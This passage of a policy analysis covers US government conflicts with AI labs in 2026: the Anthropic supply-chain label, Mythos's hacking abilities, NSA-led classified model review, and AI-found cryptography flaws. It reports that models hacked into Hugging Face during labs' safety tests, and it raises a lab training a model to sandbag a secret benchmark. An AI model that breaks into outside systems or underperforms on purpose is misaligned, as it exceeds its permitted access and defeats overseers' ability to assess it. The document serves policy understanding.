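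Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" meant deliberate deception because the law also refers to sabotage and malicious functions. Under a broader reading, she warned, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's discussions of the law pointed to different threats.

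The courts applied different definitions of risk, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Their accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin saw the government as punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw it as a customer protecting itself from a supplier that would not agree to an essential term.

The technical evidence does not settle which account is right, but it weakens part of the Pentagon's case. Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a Claude model once it is installed on the Pentagon's systems. The government eventually dropped its claim that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. That fear is more reasonable, because the military will need new versions and Anthropic trains them. But the Pentagon and its contractors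 test each version before using it, and every other AI company has the same opportunity to tamper with its own models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the oral argument in May. Her description would fit any frontier lab's model, so it supports testing all of them at least as much as excluding Anthropic's.

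### Where the dispute stands

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work. The practical result is much the same as MeriTalk described in April, when the two courts had first reached opposite conclusions. Defense contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but may use it for other customers, and civilian agencies may still buy it.

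On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government may also appeal Lin's decision, and either case could reach the Supreme Court.

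Meanwhile, other officials wanted more of Anthropic's technology. The company briefed several agencies on its Mythos model before offering it to outsiders in April. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that the administration was still working out how to adopt the model against cyber threats when government lawyers defended the designation in May. The agencies may have had different priorities, but their behavior is hard to reconcile with a shared belief that Anthropic would sabotage its own software.

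### Military use through ordinary contracts

Private labs had already gone a long way toward turning AI into a weapon, which is what safety advocates who oppose a state project often fear it would do. Anthropic, which marketed itself as cautious, allowed its model to be used in offensive cyber operations and accepted its use in the Venezuelan raid. OpenAI put its model to work at a nuclear weapons laboratory. By 2026 Anthropic permitted many military uses, and its dispute with the Pentagon was over the last two it prohibited.

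Anthropic's refusal also limited the company's own involvement more than it limited what the military could do. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", though he was judging a competitor. If every other lab accepts a use, a lab that refuses can keep its own model out of it but cannot prevent it. Safety advocates who want a firm ban on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance therefore need a law that binds the government, whichever company supplies the AI.

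Still, the dispute shows that a private lab can refuse the state and survive. Anthropic kept its company, its weights and its civilian customers. It could afford a long lawsuit because the Pentagon accounted for only part of its business, and it had unusual support. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its behalf, as did retired officers and 149 former judges with a campaign group. A small company that sold mainly to the military would have had much more trouble holding out for even the month that Anthropic waited for its first injunction. Several trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, so some suppliers may have given way privately.

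The power to refuse also depends on who holds the weights. Anthropic's prohibitions were promises in a contract, and the company could not see what soldiers typed into an installed model or stop them from breaking the terms. Its real bargaining power was that only it could train the next version. If a government had both the current weights and the team that trained their successors, as it would in a centralized project, the people who built the model would have no comparable way to refuse.

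### What secrecy would have changed

Nobody can infer from this case how a classified project would behave. Officials made their threats in a meeting with a private company, whose chief executive could describe the disagreement to reporters and go to court. The government filed its whole administrative record on the public docket, including the emails and the four-page memo, and Lin used them to show that the government's explanation kept changing. In a classified project, the same demand might be an instruction to cleared staff, and the public might never learn that anyone had asked to remove the prohibitions. A judge could still examine secret documents in private, but the government would have more grounds for withholding them and the judge would have more reason to defer.

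Secrecy might also have helped the two sides agree on compromise wording. Lin found that the private negotiations stayed respectful and that the punishment followed Amodei's public statements. But outsiders could not have known whether such a deal preserved the prohibitions or made them ineffective.

The case also provides no evidence about theft. The designation used a law about the security of military systems to settle a dispute over permitted uses. Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems left fewer copies of its weights in government hands, but did not make Anthropic's own servers harder to break into.

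Hegseth was able to cut Anthropic off partly because, as he told Amodei, the Pentagon had many other suppliers. If the labs had merged, it would have had no others, and its officials would have had much more reason to use the Defense Production Act.

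## April to September 2026: classified review of new models

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what soldiers could do with a model they already had. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that officials began to ask whether the public should have such models. Within three months the White House had put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of judging new models, used export controls that took two of them off the market, and asked OpenAI to hold back another.

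### What Mythos Preview could do

To attack software, someone has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never allowed. On April 7, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model could, when a user asked, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely.

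The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. If it found one, it wrote a report with a demonstration. Another copy of the model then judged whether the reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

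Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to do this, and attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Other labs could therefore develop a model with similar hacking skills without intending to.

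Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the unreleased model to companies and developers who maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

A company has something to gain from calling its own product dangerously powerful, so outside tests matter. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. But nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether it would beat a well-defended system.

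In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) weighed the public evidence. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, 21 large organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

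The model's main advance was in writing exploits, and other labs could expect to match it fairly soon. Officials who wanted to keep that ability from criminals would have to make the same decision about one company after another.

### Warner's remark about classified systems

On June 11, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing before release, but people on social media soon turned the remark into a story that AI had hacked the NSA.

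Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that Warner was describing an internal exercise, in which the NSA reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own networks. An unnamed official gave a more limited account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, saying that the model had identified flaws in highly secure systems within hours but could not necessarily exploit them in that time. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later wrote that nobody should read the remark literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. The NSA declined to comment.

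More than 100 other experts, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift restrictions on the Mythos models. They said the models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of the experts already used other companies' models for the same work.

The official's account is better evidence than Warner's, which reached the public third-hand, but outsiders cannot check either. Even the more modest account adds to the evidence from the SolarWinds attack that government networks are not automatically safe for model weights. The test also shows why the agencies wanted early access, which would let them find such flaws before an attacker does.

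### The draft that Trump rejected

President Trump had promised to free AI from government constraints, but by early May his administration was considering a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). A day later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House as preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

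Leading companies also agreed that month to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release. *US to evaluate upcoming models* describes tests for risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The administration did not disclose the details of the agreements.

Trump then rejected a draft executive order on frontier models a few hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version he signed on June 2 allowed up to 30 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser who had reportedly led the opposition, called the shorter period a "game changer" because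 labs could take part without delaying their releases.

The only other notable change BGR Group found was the addition of the commerce secretary to the officials consulted. Trump apparently did not object to the secret testing or the NSA's leading role. China hawks and supporters of fast development had argued over how long a review should take, but they do not seem to have negotiated over outside scrutiny.

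### What Executive Order 14409 says

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials.

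The test is only about cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a pathogen, or that deceived its developers, would not become a covered frontier model for that reason. The order deals with just one of the catastrophes safety advocates fear, though the Commerce Department's separate agreements cover some of the others.

Labs cannot refuse the NSA's judgment of their models. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its model was assessed. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but officials remain free to consider it when using powers under other laws.

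Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) pointed out that the NSA, which would make the decision, is an intelligence agency, unlike the civilian standards institute that might have done the job. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, expected the process to operate as a classified intelligence function. The NSA is technically well suited to the job because it knows how state hackers work and which flaws they use. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it might want to use a model that is good at hacking as well as assess the danger it poses.

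The order avoids the legal difficulty of classifying a company's weights. The government writes the benchmark and produces the results, so it can classify both under existing rules. The order does not prevent a lab from publishing tests it ran itself.

The rest of the process is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. These partners are meant to help protect critical infrastructure. Another section of the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better security tools.

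Under the order, the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Press reports often describe this as a period before public release, but the public would also have to wait for the partners to finish, and the order sets no limit on how long that takes. Sacks's promise of no delay depends on labs starting the review before a model is otherwise ready.

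The order does not say what happens if officials think a model is too dangerous. It says that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from citing the order as authority to block a release, but they keep existing powers, such as export controls. A standard closing clause adds that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a lab that objected to its label would have to sue under some other law.

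### The shutdown ten days later

Officials used one of those other powers on June 12, when the export controls on foreign users led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, three days earlier. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the trigger was apparently a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's refusals. Officials had no agreed threshold to apply, since the benchmark was not due until August. Anthropic thought the jailbreak did not justify the response.

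The legal basis was uncertain too. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether this theory fits an AI model, because a foreign user has only potential access to answers the model has not yet written, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access does not count as an export. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the entry for model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

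The shutdown also affected the people best placed to judge the models. Britain's AI Security Institute, whose tests had given the public some of its best evidence on Mythos Preview, lost access because its staff were foreign. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, thought the episode might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

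### GPT-5.6 goes through review

Officials next reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They were still writing the framework at the time, so the case shows how they acted in practice and may not match the finished rules.

OpenAI first showed officials its plans and described what the model could do. On June 25, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked the company to limit the release. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Outsiders do not know what standard officials applied or whether the NSA considered the model covered. The order does not require anyone to announce a designation.

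A limited preview began on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies taking part, around 20 in all. OpenAI wrote more cautiously that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report relayed by McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. If officials could strike names off OpenAI's list, they controlled who could use a private product, if only for two weeks, whereas OpenAI still chose its own customers if it only reported the list. Altman's description to his staff is probably closer to what happened, since he had less reason to be diplomatic with them.

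The public could not check whether the selection was fair. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not give details of the organizations. The order does not require officials to publish names or reasons. A security company left off the list would have had to compete against rivals with a better tool, without knowing why it was excluded.

OpenAI complied reluctantly. It wrote that it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It said the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* includes this statement and adds that the company believed the arrangement was temporary.

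The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the release the next day, 13 days after the preview began. The extra testing may have reassured officials, or OpenAI may have strengthened the model's safeguards. The order does not require officials to explain their decision in writing. This is a loss for safety advocates, because outside researchers could learn a lot from knowing which evidence satisfied the government.

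### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework around August 1. On August 4 they went through it in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules.

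Most small developers, and those who publish their models openly, were apparently not invited. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that critics worried Washington was quietly deciding who gets a head start. A company that has read the framework can plan its tests and launch dates around it, while a startup that hasn't must guess whether its next model will be covered.

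In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) summarizes their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

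The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reports that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing. It also includes a reply from Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute. He accepted that officials might need to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". This distinction is sensible, because the test questions could reveal software flaws that the NSA knows about, and a lab that had seen them could train a model to do badly on purpose. Publishing how long a review takes, who decides and how to appeal would carry neither risk.

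A column in Semafor suggested a less sinister explanation, that officials had not yet worked out how to evaluate these models and had little to hide. If so, national security is a poor reason for keeping the document secret, and outside experts would be especially useful.

The secrecy also affects people inside the labs. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "egregious" to classify how a voluntary system works, since most lab employees have no clearance. An engineer could be asked to change a model to pass a test she was not allowed to know about. The same critic thought the order was a fairly major win for people in the administration who worried about safety. Safety advocates had long wanted the government to examine powerful models before release, but they could not tell whether the examinations it now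 conducted were any good.

Even the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s had a public procedure and an appeals panel. Only companies that have seen the AI framework know whether it allows appeals.

### Is it a license in practice?

Critics from different political camps argued that the government had created a licensing system without admitting it. On June 26 the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", citing the Fable 5 shutdown and the limits on GPT-5.6. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the case at greatest length. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the president now in effect sets the standards and decides who gets early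 access and when the public can have a model.

The timing is his best evidence. OpenAI agreed to limit its model less than two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's model off the market. OpenAI had also seen the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from military business over a contract dispute. A company in that position might accept almost any request, whatever the order says about voluntary participation.

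The evidence has gaps, though. Companies may cooperate because they are worried about their own models or want good relations with a large customer. Google announced in July that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for security work, and Forlini mentions no restriction on its release. A real license also has a known penalty for going ahead without one. No lab is known to have refused a request under the new process, so the penalty for refusing is unknown. Officials imposed the export controls on Anthropic after a release and lifted them within three weeks.

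Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that the order cites no statute that could support mandatory licensing, and predicts that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it. But a company would have to sue to get that protection. OpenAI got its broad release in 13 days, far sooner than it could have expected a final judgment, so cooperating was the rational choice even if it would have won a lawsuit.

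"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of how GPT-5.6 reached the public, but it is too early to apply the phrase to every frontier model. The arrangement gives officials much of the influence of a licensing agency but few of its duties. An agency that licenses drugs or reactors must follow published standards and give reasons that a court can review.

Conner mainly fears political abuse. He imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaving out the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one company's model while the president's family invests in a competitor. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but argues that the public would have no way to find out if it did.

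He wants the government to keep the power. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overturn the restriction. Many safety advocates could accept that. A China hawk might object that Beijing would learn from the disclosure which models alarmed Washington, but a law could allow the notice to be delayed or redacted.

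### Release decisions and stolen weights

The order's opening section makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but its operative sections do little to guard the weights of frontier models. They do not set a security standard for labs, require staff vetting or specify where companies must keep the weights.

| Part of the order | Effect on release | Effect on theft of weights |
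|---|---|---|
| NSA label | Identifies models that officials may want to see first | No duty for the lab to improve its security |
| Up to 30 days of government access | May delay the launch | More people with access, under agreed protections |
| Trusted partners | Limits who uses the model first | No direct protection for the lab's servers |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | None | May fix flaws that hackers could use to enter a lab |
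| Priority for prosecuting AI-assisted hacking | None | May deter criminals, but few foreign state hackers |

Delaying a model's release does not protect its weights from theft. The weights exist once training ends, and a spy can copy them as easily during the review as afterward. An unreleased model may be a better target, because the thief would get something that American companies cannot yet buy. Limited access does make distillation harder for a while, because a rival needs the model's outputs to train its own.

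A review timed to a model's release can also come too late to prevent accidents during testing. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar incidents. The incidents at both labs happened during the labs' own safety tests.

Giving the government access to a model could add to the risk of theft. The order asks for protections against hackers and disloyal insiders when a lab gives officials access, but does not specify whether officials would receive a copy of the weights or connect to the lab's servers. A connection would be much safer, because officials could test the model without creating another copy to protect.

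The label could improve security if it came with duties. Congress could require any lab whose model the NSA designates to meet one of RAND's higher security levels before it finishes training its next model, and could pay for part of the work. That would apply the strictest rules to the models most useful to foreign hackers. It would also give the NSA more power over the labs, so labs would need a way to appeal the agency's secret judgment.

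Officials were also considering extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal. Once an open model is released, anyone can download its weights, so the government could not correct a mistaken review by closing accounts or barring foreign users, as it had with Fable 5. It would have to persuade the developer to delay release or find a law that let it forbid publication, because Executive Order 14409 does not give it that power.

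## October to December 2026: intelligence agencies take the lead

Executive Order 14409 had let the NSA decide which models deserved special attention. In October 2026 President Trump chose the official who oversees the NSA to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. By December, news reports described months of private talks in which officials had tried to slow the labs' research on mathematics that could weaken the encryption protecting the internet.

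### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on October 4. He has been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also list Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Ruberry adds the defense secretary and David Sacks, and describes Ferguson as leading the force alongside Clayton.

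In the post that serves as the force's charter, Trump told its members to coordinate federal efforts to keep America's lead, protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. They will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Within 120 days, or by about February 1, 2027, they must report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that Trump did not say what powers the force would have or who would oversee it.

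Writing a report gives the group no control over a lab, but its members already have considerable power through their own offices. Michael and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth excluded Anthropic from military work in March. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies over competition and consumer protection. Clayton oversees the agency that assesses new models. If the members agreed on what they wanted from a lab, they could put a lot of pressure on it without any new law.

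The choice of Clayton suggests that the White House sees frontier AI largely as an intelligence matter. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the Axios journalist VandeHei (2026) thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the appointment. He describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models by attacking them and to handle a sudden failure of encryption.

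In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, had told a conference, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing program.

Some Republicans had doubts about leaving the results with the NSA. *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), a June letter on the website of Ted Budd of North Carolina, notes that the executive order lets the NSA's director decide when to share model assessments with developers and researchers, and argues that open findings help later research. CAISI is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

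In public, the administration promised light regulation. Days before he announced the force, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord, which the Associated Press described as letting the industry in effect police itself.

### What the labs found

Encryption protects online banking, private messages and the servers where labs keep their weights. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so an AI system that is very good at mathematics might find a way to break it.

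Some early results were public. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which could break some of today's encryption. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Neither attack affected a system in use.

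The labs told officials more than they told the public. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google informed the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei does not identify his sources. Anthropic and OpenAI have since confirmed that they found weaknesses and reported them, but not the prediction about computing power.

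OpenAI may have restricted its own research too. In mid-November, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told researchers not to use the company's AI for mathematics that might defeat encryption, because success could "melt the internet". Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, attributes this account to The Information, a technology news site.

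### The reported request to pause

On December 3, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's account of the article, the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, and neither the companies nor the agency had confirmed the request. Three days later, VandeHei reported that the administration had asked for a pause and that it was unclear whether every lab had agreed. The second report makes the story more credible, although both may have relied on the same sources.

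One of the officials' fears, VandeHei writes, was that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. Much of the protection RAND designed for model weights would do little to prevent such a theft. A lab can make copying a huge file out of a building very slow, but a method for attacking a cipher might fit on a few pages or in a mathematician's memory. The obvious defense is to restrict the method to a few vetted people, so the request made sense as a security measure.

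It would also have given an intelligence agency influence over what private companies study. The NSA breaks codes, so it could have its own uses for a weakness that only a small team knew about. According to Faisal, *The New York Times* also reported that the agency had spent months running its own AI tests of cryptographic standards and was keeping the results secret. As in its dispute with academic cryptographers in the 1970s, the NSA seems to have asked for cooperation rather than invoked a law.

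### Two warnings and a joint statement

On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies publicly announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

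Both could be correct. The NSA's notice concerned national security systems, which hold secrets that may need protection for decades, so a weakness that nobody can exploit this year could still seriously threaten them. But a bank reading the announcements could not tell how worried it should be.

The remedy in both cases was to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics meant to withstand quantum computers. That advice was confusing too, because on November 30 Anthropic had published papers describing a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The attack would require a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. The papers were unrelated to the discoveries that alarmed the government, but many people mixed them up. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes online rumors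 that RSA, a common encryption method, had collapsed and that banks would be vulnerable within weeks. Two people familiar with the disclosures told the *Financial Times* that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version that protects many websites.

On December 5, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both labs, working independently, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods used for internet security while they were testing unreleased models. According to the statement, they reported these weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and wrote that the new standards do not have these weaknesses. Both planned to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

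The statement said the companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The labs had therefore publicly accepted keeping the knowledge among few people, which was part of what the NSA reportedly wanted, but the statement did not mention a request to pause or announce that they had paused. Johnson reads the statement as resisting limits on American companies' cryptographic research, and it does argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

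On December 8, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause this research (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Saying that it isn't slowing AI does not settle the matter, since an agency could ask for a pause in one field while letting the rest of AI development go ahead. Both the companies and the government have confirmed the discoveries, but the claim that the NSA asked for a pause still depends on unnamed sources.

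Nobody outside this small circle can check how serious the weaknesses are. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the flaws break them or only reduce their safety margin. This secrecy probably did not require classification, because the research belonged to private companies that agreed to keep it quiet, much as American physicists did with papers on fission in 1940. A Chinese laboratory now knows from the announcement, though, that there are weaknesses to find.

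### Goldwasser's case against slowing down

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, objected to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports closer cooperation between labs, security agencies and cryptographers. She thinks researchers must be careful about disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, especially while people need time to fix them, but she distinguishes this from discovering less. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and she doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a handful of labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though many cryptographers make the same argument.

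A pause is the best protection if Chinese researchers could learn of an attack only by stealing it, because the attack would stay undiscovered. If they would soon find it themselves, a pause would only delay Americans in learning of the danger.

The scope of the pause also matters. The labs already know enough to tell people to replace their old encryption, so further work on breaking it may add little to public safety and would create more secrets to steal. But everyone is now being urged to move to the new standards, which need more testing before the world depends on them, and a pause on all cryptography research would stop that testing. A limit on developing practical attacks against systems still in use would be easier to defend, and the labs' new safeguards seem close to that.

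### Models "rejected or pulled back"

VandeHei's broader claim matters more for state control. He writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and says it isn't clear why officials hide it.

He does not name the models, the companies or a source. Some of the cases may already be public, such as Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. If there are others, labs have accepted refusals without disclosing them, and the voluntary review works more like a license than the executive order implies. The NSA's statement that it isn't slowing AI suggests otherwise. Members of Congress could have Clayton testify under oath about how many models officials have turned down, which would test the claim better than another anonymous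 report.

VandeHei calls what he found "smart, proactive thinking". He may be right about the officials' judgment, but outsiders would need to know which models the officials rejected, and why, to check. Officials could mistakenly keep a useful tool from hospitals or network defenders, or allow a dangerous one to be sold.

Rejecting a release also doesn't protect the weights, and the lab may keep using the model internally to build the next one. Several proposals from 2026 try to address these problems, but they differ on who would make the final decision.

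### OpenAI's blueprint: mandatory tests, private decisions

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on June 2, the same day Trump signed the executive order. The plan proposes CAISI, rather than the NSA, as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly and give it access to classified computers. The security agencies would lend it experts and data.

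Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would test what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked, then recommend changes. It could not block the release, which would be the developer's decision. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

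The deadline would prevent officials from holding a model indefinitely. But an administration that disliked regulation could underfund CAISI until it missed its deadlines, and the mandatory test would then have little effect.

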